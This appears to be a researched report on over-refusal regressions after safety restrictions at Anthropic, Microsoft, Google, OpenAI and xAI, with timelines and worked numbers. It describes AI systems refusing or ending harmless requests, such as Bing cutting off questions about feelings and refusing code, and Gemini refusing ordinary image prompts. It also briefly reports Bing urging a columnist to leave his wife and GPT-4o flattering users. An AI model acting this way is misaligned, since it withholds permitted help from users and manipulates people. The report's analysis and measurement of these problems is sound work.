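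Raising the threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but Anthropic says the retrained classifier got better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Outsiders can't confirm that because Anthropic did not publish the false-positive rate or the share of harmful requests missed for either the old or the retrained classifier.

An invented example shows why both numbers matter. Out of 1,000 biology requests, 900 are harmless and 100 are ones that Anthropic wants to block. The old classifier blocks 900 in total, and the new one blocks 135, a reduction of 85%. Two very different classifiers could produce that result:

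| | Old classifier | New classifier, accurate | New classifier, leaky |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless requests blocked, out of 900 | 800 | 35 | 75 |
| Requests correctly blocked, out of 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Total blocked | 900 | 135 | 135 |
| False-positive rate | 89% | 4% | 8% |
| Share missed | 0% | 0% | 40% |

Anthropic's checks make something as bad as the leaky classifier unlikely. But "generally" could cover quite a wide range of performance.

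In August, Anthropic's 85% reduction referred to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If fallbacks on elementary questions fell by 85% while virology and other professional work stayed blocked, total fallbacks should have fallen by less than 85%. Both descriptions could be roughly right if elementary questions caused nearly all the fallbacks, which would mean the launch classifier had mostly been stopping students, patients and curious people. If elementary questions caused a smaller share, one of the descriptions is imprecise.

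Either way, a virologist should not have expected much improvement. The update mainly helped people whose questions had been furthest from anything dangerous.

### Fable 5.1 in September

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and said its cybersecurity safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. MacRumors (2026) repeated this claim as a promise to Claude Code users. But elsewhere in its announcement, Anthropic said these users could expect about 60% fewer *interventions* per session on average, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) used that version.

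The difference matters because interventions include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. Anthropic had also changed which blocks were correct by allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's rules had prohibited. Suppose 30 of 100 interventions had been for this kind of work and the total then fell to 40. The new rule would eliminate those 30, and the other 70 would fall to 40, a 43% reduction. The whole 60% reduction is still an improvement for programmers, but not all of it is evidence of a more accurate classifier.

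It's also unclear what baseline Anthropic used. It compared the new safeguards with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which may mean those in place since July, when it made the coding filter stricter. For example, if July's change raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60% cut would bring them down to 60, only 40% below the June level. Anthropic reported in the Fable 5.1 system card that there were fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, so the update probably more than offset July's change, but it didn't say how many fewer.

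The same system card says Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Fable 5.1 continued to send several kinds of security work to Opus models, including penetration testing, in which professionals look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with its owner's permission.

Some of Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduced Fable 5's performance. On AutomationBench, which tests how well models carry out business tasks, Anthropic scored a task as zero whenever the safeguards interrupted Fable 5. Fable 5 got 17.1%, compared with 26.9% for Opus 5 and 31.4% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says interventions probably lowered the Fable models' results on its benchmarks, but it doesn't separate their effect from differences in ability, so the whole gap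 between Fable 5 and Opus 5 shouldn't be attributed to the safeguards. The gap would still matter to a customer choosing a model for office work.

### Was there a better option?

Anthropic's main defence of the biology block is that the alternative was a delay of weeks or months. Mowshowitz similarly argues that without the broad safeguards, users would have kept using Opus for everything rather than getting unrestricted access to the model, so getting Opus in 5% of cases was still an improvement.

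The timing supports Anthropic's estimate. The August update came 59 days after the launch, although the suspension took up 19 of those days and may have drawn staff away from the biology classifier. Holding Fable 5 back until the update was ready would have denied programmers and writers much useful access without helping biologists.

But this defence assumes that Anthropic had to choose between blocking almost all of biology and delaying the release. It could perhaps have made exceptions for the simplest questions before launch. Anthropic didn't need two months of public use to learn that people ask what protein is or what their lab results mean. Its best answer is that every exception gives attackers something to imitate, so it had to test the classifier against disguised requests before trusting it. That is a good reason to delay exceptions for virology, but a much less convincing one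 for school biology.

The threat was real, at least by Anthropic's account. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported in September that the company had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. This is evidence that some dangerous users have scientific training, but not that Anthropic needed such a wide safety margin to stop them.

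Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before the launch, praised the model but still called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

### Access for vetted scientists

No classifier can fully solve the problem for professional biologists, because a vaccine researcher and someone developing a weapon may send exactly the same request. An access programme lets a provider check who users are and ask what they intend to do, so the provider can safely allow work that a filter for the general public has to block.

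Anthropic announced plans for such a programme when it launched Fable 5, and said some biomedical researchers and companies could join within weeks. Twelve weeks later, when it released Fable 5.1, it said it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, in partnership with the US government. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, described the programme as invite-only at that stage.

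In June, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for approved researchers. By September, it was instead offering them Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. This is more cautious, and it means approved researchers could still have harmless requests blocked, though presumably much less often.

Access later became somewhat broader. In September, Anthropic was limiting Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations, which left out most of the world's biologists. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply through the programme, and security teams can apply through the separate Cyber Verification Program. Applying is better than waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic hasn't said how many applicants it accepts or how long they wait.

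Verification also does little for people who only occasionally ask about biology. A schoolteacher preparing a lesson on viruses or a patient worried about a toxin is unlikely to apply to a programme for professional researchers, and probably wouldn't qualify. Their access still depends on how well the classifier recognises harmless questions.

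## What happened when restrictions were tightened after an incident?

Anthropic added a stricter coding filter before Fable 5's return because Amazon researchers had got past the old safeguards. Four other companies also tightened restrictions after incidents: Microsoft on Bing Chat in 2023, Google on Gemini's images in 2024, OpenAI on ChatGPT in 2025 and xAI on Grok in 2026. People often complain that companies overreact to incidents. To test that, we need to know what each restriction stopped and how long it lasted.

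### Bing Chat

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers. Within days, it was giving disturbing replies in some long conversations. In The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), the columnist Kevin Roose described how the chatbot wrote about wanting to hack computers and spread misinformation, then declared that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. The chatbot also compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Bing AI Ends Chat When Prompted About 'Feelings'* (2023).

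Microsoft had already suggested a cause in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, replies could become repetitive or drift from the intended tone. The model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the tone of the person it was talking to.

On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day. A turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation.

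Microsoft's cap on Bing differed from an ordinary refusal because it blocked the sixth question in a session whatever the topic, so nearly everything it stopped was harmless. Users could ask the question again in a new session, but it might not make sense without the earlier conversation. Someone planning a holiday over 12 questions would have needed three sessions and had to explain the plan again twice.

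Microsoft defended the cap when announcing it in another post in its series *The new Bing & Edge*, saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure is not much use for judging the cap's effect, because a conversation with 20 or 40 messages would also have hit it. Microsoft had located the problem at 15 questions and above, so a limit of five is hard to derive from it and left a very wide safety margin.

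A second restriction was less predictable. On 22 February, a Bloomberg reporter thanked Bing for being cheerful, and Bing suggested the follow-up "How do you feel about being a search engine?" When she clicked it, Bing replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. She asked whether she had said something wrong and got several blank responses. Asking to call the chatbot Sydney, Microsoft's internal name for it, also ended the chat. Bing wouldn't name its favourite film either, though that question didn't end the conversation, according to gHacks' *Microsoft trying to make Bing Chat AI emotionless*.

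Bing itself had suggested the question about feelings, so it is hard to argue that Microsoft's rules prohibited it. That makes the refusal a clear case of over-refusal. Microsoft didn't confirm that it had restricted the subject. A spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the company had updated the service several times and would keep tuning it.

The cap started to rise after four days:

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
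|---|---:|---:|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100, then 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| 25–26 March (a weekend test) | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Users' objections seem to have helped persuade Microsoft to raise the limits. In *The new Bing and Edge*, which announced the first increase, Microsoft said that many testers had asked for longer chats and that ordinary searches would stop counting towards the daily total. The original cap had therefore been tighter than it looked. Digital Trends (2023) dates the increases to 24 February and 8 March, and Microsoft credited the March increase to steady progress with quality.

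In early March, the limit briefly fell from eight turns back to six. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* reported that Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, apologised and called this a "regression", a programming term for an accidental step backwards. The next day, he said the service should be mostly back to normal.

By mid-March, the cap had reached 15 turns, according to Endicott (2023), in *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. Microsoft had originally said trouble began at that length. OnMSFT (2023) reported the weekend test of 20 turns. Okemwa (2023), in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, dates the rise to 30 turns to 1 June, 104 days after the first cap. Bing had launched with no limit, so even this increase didn't fully restore what testers had lost.

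The other refusals also took several updates to reduce. On 28 February, Parakhin promised a significant reduction in cases where Bing "refuses to reply for no apparent reason", according to Neowin (2023). Five weeks later, he announced another update, meant first to reduce Bing's refusals to create things such as code, and then to reduce how often it ended conversations. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat Upgrade v98 Rolling Out Reducing Refusals & Disengagements* (2023) quotes him calling it "Prompt v98", which suggests Microsoft was editing the chatbot's instructions rather than retraining the model.

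Bing may have refused to write code because instructions meant to stop it from discussing its feelings had made it more reluctant in general, even with unrelated requests, but those refusals could also have had a separate cause. Microsoft was changing the product daily, so outsiders had little chance of matching a refusal to a particular change.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024. Users soon found that it produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. On 22 February, Google stopped the app from generating any images of people, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

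The next day, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, named two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't always produce players of one ethnicity, but it hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some entirely harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

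Android Central reported that the tuning for diversity had gone too far and made Gemini cautious, but Raghavan didn't say that the tuning caused the caution. The tuning explains why Gemini drew the wrong people, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model sometimes refused to draw anyone. Raghavan also said that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group, which implies that it had been doing so.

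Raghavan wrote that the excessive caution developed "over time", but didn't say whether that was before or after the launch. If it was after, Gemini regressed unintentionally within its first three weeks. If it was before, users never had a version that worked better, so this was over-refusal but not a regression.

The pause was certainly a regression. Google had found that Gemini was refusing too many harmless requests for pictures of people, and it first responded by blocking all such requests. Users could no longer get a picture of a person walking a dog, one of Raghavan's examples of an ordinary request.

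On 26 February, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have the feature back in "the next couple of weeks, few weeks" (Faus, 2024, *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks*). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the company had got it wrong and promised better launch procedures and more thorough testing (NPR, 2024).

Google announced on 28 August 2024 that Gemini would resume generating images of people, 188 days after it paused the feature (Axios, *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people*, 2024). According to Google's *New in Gemini*, only paying Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise customers would get the feature, in English, as an early version released over the following days.

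Free users waited about twice as long. On 9 October 2024, Google gave them its new image model, Imagen 3, but they still couldn't make pictures of people, according to 9to5Google (2024). Some free users gained that ability the following winter, Li reported in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*. By February 2025, most free users had it.

Google barred the restored feature from generating photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, depictions of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. A parent who wanted a birthday card with a child on it would therefore still be refused, but this wasn't over-refusal because Google's rules required it.

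### ChatGPT and mental health

OpenAI's restrictions followed the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine in April 2025. He had talked extensively with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI, according to Edwards (2025) in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. On 26 August, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about users in crisis. The company said it had planned to wait until after its next major update to say more, but that recent cases had made it important to do so immediately.

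A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced plans to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to introduce parental controls within a month.

The routing had begun by late September, and users of the older GPT-4o noticed. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained it in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. It decided separately for each message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked.

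OpenAI's switch was much more precise than Microsoft's cap or Google's pause, since it affected only some messages and users still got an answer. But "sensitive and emotional" covers many messages that involve no danger, since a person writing a eulogy or describing a divorce might be sad but not at risk. Users also had to suspect a switch before they would think to ask about it. OpenAI had announced the plan, but Turley was responding to strong reactions, so many people apparently learned about the test by noticing its effects.

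Gizmodo reported that users complained ChatGPT had been "lobotomized", giving worse answers with less personality. Those complaints are mostly about quality rather than refusals, so the evidence that routing made ChatGPT refuse more harmless requests is indirect.

The best evidence comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On 14 October, he wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, which made it less useful or enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had mitigated the serious problems and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. Altman had an interest in pleasing frustrated customers, but companies rarely admit that a safety measure made their product worse.

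Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, disputed the claim that ChatGPT had been restrictive, asking whether that was why it had been recommending that children harm and kill themselves, according to Sherwood News. The claim and Hawley's criticism could both have been right, because a poorly aimed restriction can interfere with adults who are in no danger and still fail to protect a teenager who is.

Two weeks after Altman's post, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes work with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI said that after an update, 65% to 80% fewer responses fell short of the behaviour it wanted. In tests about suicide, the share of responses that met its standard rose from 77% to 91%, The Decoder reported. In tests about emotional dependency on the chatbot, the share rose from 50% to 97%.

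The update clearly helped, but 9% of the responses about suicide still fell short. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o. This is a decent argument for the routing, since it suggests that sending a vulnerable GPT-4o user to GPT-5 could roughly halve the risk of a bad answer. However, OpenAI published the figures a month after the routing began, and the September version may have done worse.

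It is unclear how much OpenAI had loosened its restrictions by late 2026. Altman had promised to release a version of ChatGPT that behaved more like GPT-4o and, from December 2025, to allow erotica for verified adults. Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* reports that he later said these freedoms wouldn't apply in every case and that OpenAI would treat people in a mental health crisis very differently from other users.

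These were plans, and they don't show that anyone relaxed a restriction. In a later update on its mental health work, OpenAI described further safeguards, including safety notifications to parents and tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It also reported that a court had combined several lawsuits about ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding in California. Those lawsuits give OpenAI good reason to be careful about relaxing restrictions.

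### Grok's image edits

In January 2026, xAI restricted image editing in its chatbot Grok after people used it to sexualise pictures of real people. The victims weren't using the product and had no way to opt out. Once someone has posted such a picture, the company can't undo the harm by fixing its filter. Of the four incidents, this one most clearly justifies acting before a precise filter is ready.

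It isn't established that xAI's restriction on edits blocked harmless requests, though it could easily have done so. Hypothetical examples include a swimwear shop asking to change the background of a catalogue photograph, or someone asking to remove a stranger from their own beach picture. Without documented cases of Grok refusing harmless edits that it previously made, the episode isn't evidence that companies overreact.

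xAI also had less excuse for being surprised than Microsoft did. When Google brought back images of people in August 2024, Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again* contrasted Gemini's ban on identifiable individuals with the "problematic deepfakes" that Grok was generating. Faking a picture of a politician isn't the same as undressing someone in a photograph, and a filter for one wouldn't necessarily stop the other. Still, the general danger of letting Grok depict real people was public knowledge more than a year before the restriction. A company that prepares a precise filter during that time has less need of a blunt one later.

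### Did the companies overreact?

A restriction can inconvenience many people and still be right, so Altman's admission doesn't settle whether OpenAI's was justified. He said OpenAI had accepted the inconvenience because the problem was serious. A fairer test is whether the company had another option that would have prevented about as much harm while blocking fewer harmless requests.

When an incident first becomes public, a more targeted fix may not be available. The company often doesn't know how common the problem is. Microsoft later spoke of a "handful of cases", but it could hardly have been sure of that on the first day. A company can impose a cap or a pause within hours, but a filter that separates harmful requests from harmless ones takes longer to build, and the harm continues in the meantime.

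Suppose that an image feature gets a million requests a day, of which 200 are harmful, and a precise filter will take two weeks to build. The filter will catch 190 of the 200 and block 1% of the harmless requests:

| | Harmful requests stopped per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Feature left on, no filter | 0 | 0 |
| Feature switched off | 200 | 999,800 |
| Feature on, precise filter | 190 | about 10,000 |

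Switching the feature off for those two weeks would block 2,800 harmful requests, along with about 5,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. As with a lowered classifier threshold, whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. It probably is worthwhile to prevent sexualised pictures of real people, but probably not to prevent historically implausible pictures of medieval kings.

Once the filter is ready, keeping the feature off stops only ten more harmful requests a day than the filter would, and blocks about 990,000 more harmless ones. That is 99,000 harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one stopped. Although the restriction and the harm are the same as before, the argument for keeping the feature off is about twenty times weaker than it was before the filter was ready.

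This makes the length of a restriction at least as important as its initial severity. By that standard, Google deserves the most criticism. Its pause in February 2024 was understandable, because banning only historical scenes would have left the second fault in place, and Gemini might have kept refusing to draw particular groups. It is harder to believe that Google needed six months, and a year for free users, before Gemini could safely draw an ordinary modern adult. The main harm was offensive or inaccurate pictures, which were a real problem for a company that wants people to trust its products, but hardly an emergency.

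Google's delay may have been partly justified. Hassabis's estimate suggests that the company had meant to move faster, and its engineers may have found that fixing one fault made the other worse. It is difficult to tune a model to draw whoever users ask for without stereotypes or historical errors. A second embarrassing launch could also have led to a longer pause. Raghavan's explanation and the August announcement don't give enough detail to determine how much of the delay was necessary.

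Microsoft's five-turn cap was more defensible than ending conversations over a question about feelings. The cap was probably too low, because a limit of 14 would have fitted the company's own diagnosis and been just as quick to introduce. But it was easy to understand, users could avoid most of its effect by starting a new conversation, and Microsoft tripled it within about a month. When asked about feelings, Bing could have replied that it was a computer program and had none, then continued helping with the search.

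OpenAI's routing is the hardest to judge. It began in September, within weeks of the lawsuit becoming public, but Raine had died in April, so it wasn't a hurried response to his death. It also wasn't especially blunt. The possible harm was far worse than in Google's case, and the loss most users reported was of a preferred style of answer. Many people would accept that loss to reduce the risk, but whether it was justified depends on how many harmless conversations the system rerouted and what happened to them, which OpenAI hasn't made public.

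Companies may overreact to an incident because a widely reported death or hostile conversation can lead to lawsuits and political pressure, while refusing thousands of people's harmless requests rarely attracts much attention. But companies also feel pressure to loosen restrictions. Microsoft raised Bing's limit for testers four days after imposing the cap, and OpenAI promised to relax its rules while senators were demanding tighter ones. Over-refusal can also cause a scandal, as it did for Google.

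These cases also can't show how often companies overreact, because in all of them a company tightened its restrictions. They leave out incidents after which a company did too little or nothing, so someone who looked only at these cases could easily conclude that companies are too cautious.

### Did anyone measure the cost?

Microsoft came closest to estimating what users would lose from a restriction before imposing it. Its figures on conversation length showed that it had considered how many people the cap would affect, but they couldn't measure what those people lost, because they didn't distinguish someone who stopped after the fifth turn with an answer from someone who gave up.

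The company had a much better system for measuring harmful replies. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's April description of its safeguards, explains that an AI model played the user in simulated conversations. GPT-4 then labelled the harmful replies, using guidelines that Microsoft had refined until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with people's. Microsoft repeated the measurements whenever it changed the product or its safeguards.

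The document says these new measures covered jailbreaks, harmful content and ungrounded content (statements that Bing's sources didn't support). It doesn't mention wrongful refusals. Microsoft also measured "product performance", but didn't say whether that included them. The same system could have tested for over-refusal with little extra work, by simulating harmless conversations about feelings or code and counting how many Bing ended. Parakhin's promises of a "significant" and then a "big" reduction in refusals suggest that Microsoft was counting something, but he gave no numbers.

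When Google restored Gemini's pictures of people, it described improved evaluation sets but didn't publish how often Gemini had refused harmless prompts before or after the pause. OpenAI's figures from October 2025 count responses that fell short of what it wanted in sensitive conversations, but not how many ordinary conversations the router had treated as sensitive.

OpenAI later checked one safeguard for side effects. When GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI tested safety summaries, which are short notes that help the model recognise risks that only become clear over time. With the summaries, safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without them.

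That is the right kind of comparison, and other companies should copy it. But it covered the summaries, not the 2025 routing, and a preference test is a poor way to find rare refusals. If a safeguard wrongly stopped one everyday chat in 500, a test of 500 chats would have a 37% chance of missing them all (0.998⁵⁰⁰). Even if the test included one or two, they would barely affect the average preference.

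A direct measurement would be fairly simple. After tightening a restriction, a company could have reviewers decide how many of 1,000 randomly chosen blocked or rerouted requests were harmless. If 950 were, the true share would very likely be within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. Multiplying that share by the daily number of blocked or rerouted requests would give an estimate of the harmless requests affected each day. For mental health conversations, the company would have to protect users' privacy, perhaps by removing names or asking permission first. With a total ban such as Google's, the company wouldn't need reviewers, because it could count the requests for pictures of people that it had fulfilled the week before.

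## How quickly were these regressions noticed and reversed?

Companies rarely counted the harmless requests that their restrictions blocked, but there are often enough dates to work out how long a restriction lasted. In this table, a fix is any loosening, however small, and a blank cell means no documented date or outcome.

| Case | Part changed | Date of change | First public report | Company acknowledgement | First fix | State in late 2026 |
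|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, five-turn cap | Usage limit, intended | 17 Feb 2023 | 17 Feb 2023 | 17 Feb 2023 | 21 Feb 2023 (4 days) | |
| Bing Chat, unexplained refusals | Probably instructions | | 22 Feb 2023 | 28 Feb 2023 | 28 Feb 2023, promised | |
| GPT-4, opinion questions | Unclear | March–June 2023 | 2023 | | | |
| Claude 2.1 | Probably training | 2023 | 2023 | March 2024 | March 2024, in a new model | Replaced |
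| Gemini, pictures of people | Feature switched off, intended | 22 Feb 2024 | 22 Feb 2024 | 22 Feb 2024 | 28 Aug 2024 (188 days) | Restored with limits |
| GPT-4o, August version | Unclear | Aug 2024 | By 2025 | | | |
| ChatGPT, "David Mayer" | Filter, unintended | | 30 Nov 2024 | By 4 Dec 2024 | By 4 Dec 2024 | Name restored |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, survivors' accounts | Probably training | 6 May 2025 | By 9 May 2025 | May 2025, complaint only | | No documented repair |
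| ChatGPT, sensitive topics | Routing, intended | Sept 2025 | By 28 Sept 2025 | 14 Oct 2025 | | Unclear |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Classifier and routing, partly intended | Feb 2026 | 12 Feb 2026 | | | Unclear |
| AI Studio filters | Unclear | About 10 March 2026 | About 10 March 2026 | | | Unclear |
| Opus 4.7, cybersecurity | Classifier, partly intended | 16 April 2026 | April 2026 | 16 April 2026, in part | | Unclear |
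| Opus 4.7, malware reminder | Instruction, unintended | 16 April 2026 | April 2026 | | About 18 April 2026 (2 days), in some products | Unclear |
| Fable 5, covert safeguard | Classifier, intended | 9 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | About 11 June 2026 (2 days), made visible | No documented removal |
| Fable 5, biology | Classifier, intended | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 7 Aug 2026 (59 days) | Partly loosened |
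| Fable 5, coding | Classifier, intended | 1 July 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 1 Sept 2026 (62 days), in Fable 5.1 | Partly loosened |
| Claude Code, copies of games | Instruction | | Oct 2026 | 30 Oct 2026 | | No documented fix |

Some of these regressions are well established. For others, such as the AI Studio filters, the evidence that refusals rose at all is weak.

### How long the fixes took

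Only six cases have at least an approximate day for both the change and the first fix. Five of those regressions were intended, and their first fixes took about 2, 4, 59, 62 and 188 days. The malware reminder is the only unintended one, and Anthropic fixed it in some products after about two days.

One case isn't enough to show that companies fix unintended regressions sooner. The six cases are mostly intended regressions because companies usually announce those, which gives outsiders a starting date. The unintended block on David Mayer's name has no known starting date.

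Among the intended regressions, fixes seem to come quickly when the company has a replacement ready. Microsoft could raise Bing's cap by changing a number, and Anthropic could make the covert safeguard visible by using the fallback it already had for biology. But Anthropic had to retrain a classifier to narrow the biology block, and Google had to get an image model to draw people properly.

Having a replacement doesn't guarantee a quick fix. Google kept the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro running on Vertex after redirecting that version's name on the main API, so it could probably have reversed the redirect within hours.

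### Instructions, classifiers and training

A provider can rewrite an instruction in minutes, while retraining a model can take weeks, so we'd expect faulty instructions to be fixed sooner. The cases, including the malware reminder and Bing's unexplained refusals, tend to fit this expectation. Microsoft promised to reduce Bing's refusals six days after Bloomberg's reporter ran into one. The only probable training fault with a documented fix is Claude 2.1's, which lasted at least two months, until Anthropic released its next generation of models.

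Three cases are far too few to settle the question, because even if the kind of change made no difference, the training fault would be the slowest of the three a third of the time. The causes of the Bing and Claude 2.1 refusals are also uncertain. Fixes to filters and classifiers vary in speed too. OpenAI unblocked a name within days, while Anthropic took about two months to loosen each of Fable 5's two filters.

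OpenAI repaired a different kind of fault in both ways, which allows a cleaner comparison. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and edited the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the problem. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours.

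The new instructions therefore arrived first, but only by a day or two. OpenAI removed the trained behaviour within about four days of completing the release because it could restore an earlier model. A provider could presumably remove a trained refusal just as quickly if it were also willing to give up the update's improvements.

### What the intervals leave out

Most of these cases became public because people complained, and complaints also push companies to act. A regression that affected a few hundred nurses could last for years without anyone writing about it, so the known cases may have been fixed faster than average. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because a company that repairs a fault within an hour may never have to mention it.

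Leaving out unresolved regressions can make companies look much faster at fixing them. The six regressions with documented fixes lasted a median of about 32 days. Six more began in a known month but have no documented fix: the August version of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT's routing, GPT-5.3-Codex, the AI Studio filters and Opus 4.7's cybersecurity classifier. If none of these has been fixed, each has lasted longer than 188 days, and the median for all 12 is at least 188 days. The real median is probably between 32 and 188 days, because companies may have loosened some of these restrictions without saying so.

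A provider can also retire the model before anyone establishes whether the fault was fixed. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice* (2025) scheduled the version that had broken the trauma survivors' app for retirement 44 days after its release. In April 2026, Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* gave 16 October 2026 as the retirement date for the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google has since let existing customers keep using it for now.

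The third problem is that a first fix often reverses only a small part of the regression. Microsoft's first increase to Bing's chat limit added one turn, Google ended its 188-day pause only for paying customers, and Anthropic's August update left professional biology requests blocked.

The fix for the covert safeguard may have increased over-refusal, as Anthropic expected. Without this case, the median of the other five intervals is 59 days. Anthropic also announced the fix before it was fully in place. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it said that visible fallbacks would start that week, but that some API users would wait a few more days to see the reason for a refusal. It then suspended the model that Friday, so some developers may not have seen the finished change until July.

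### Who noticed first

Users and developers were the first to notice most of the unannounced regressions, often within days, because the model had stopped doing something they needed. One Cursor customer reported the Opus 4.7 blocks in *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"* after first trying the model that morning.

Companies that sell access to other companies' models can also spot a problem early. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, someone who appears to work for Cursor replied that the new model's filters were noticeably stricter than those of Opus 4.6 and that Cursor was seeing many false positives on legitimate code. Cursor can see the same error across many accounts, while a single customer may assume that a block is their own fault. Cursor could also compare how often requests to each model were blocked.

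A few developers had their own tests. After the Gemini change in May 2025, one of them wrote in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* that their internal tests were consistently failing. The developer was worried about slow and inaccurate replies rather than refusals, but similar tests with harmless requests would also catch a rise in refusals.

Researchers found the changes in GPT-4's answers to opinion questions and in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by running the same prompts on the older and newer versions of each model. This takes much longer than writing a complaint, but it can reveal regressions that no single user would notice. A user whose question GPT-4o refused that August had little reason to suspect that the refusal rate had doubled.

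The covert safeguard on Fable 5 was different because users weren't meant to detect it. Willison (2026) credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it on 10 June, after Anthropic had described it in a 319-page system card. By that night, Anthropic had told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible. The quick reversal therefore depended on Anthropic having disclosed the safeguard.

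In the cases documented here, the company was never the first to report an unintended rise in refusals. Companies may have caught other such faults before release, when they affected no one.

Companies can easily underestimate complaints. In the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude had got worse at programming, and a senior director at the chip company AMD wrote that it couldn't be trusted with complex engineering. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* mentions a theory that people had simply grown used to Claude and noticed its flaws more. When Axios asked about the complaints, Anthropic pointed to a 6 March post explaining how to change the amount of reasoning Claude did. A change to that setting was part of the problem, but Anthropic later found two other faults.

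### Anthropic's account of the Claude Code faults

On 23 April 2026, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which explains three faults found in its investigation. None of them concerned refusals, but the report is a useful standard for judging how companies explain refusal problems.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long pauses made the program appear frozen. It restored the old default on 7 April, 34 days later. Internal tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, so Anthropic first responded to complaints by making the setting easier to find, but most users did not change it. Technical difficulty had little to do with the delay.

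Anthropic introduced the second fault, a bug in Claude Code, on 26 March. When a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete some of the model's old reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning after every turn, so Claude increasingly lacked its earlier reasoning for what it was doing. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug 15 days after introducing it.

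Code reviews and automated tests had missed the bug, partly because it appeared only in conversations left idle. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. One changed how the program displayed reasoning and hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

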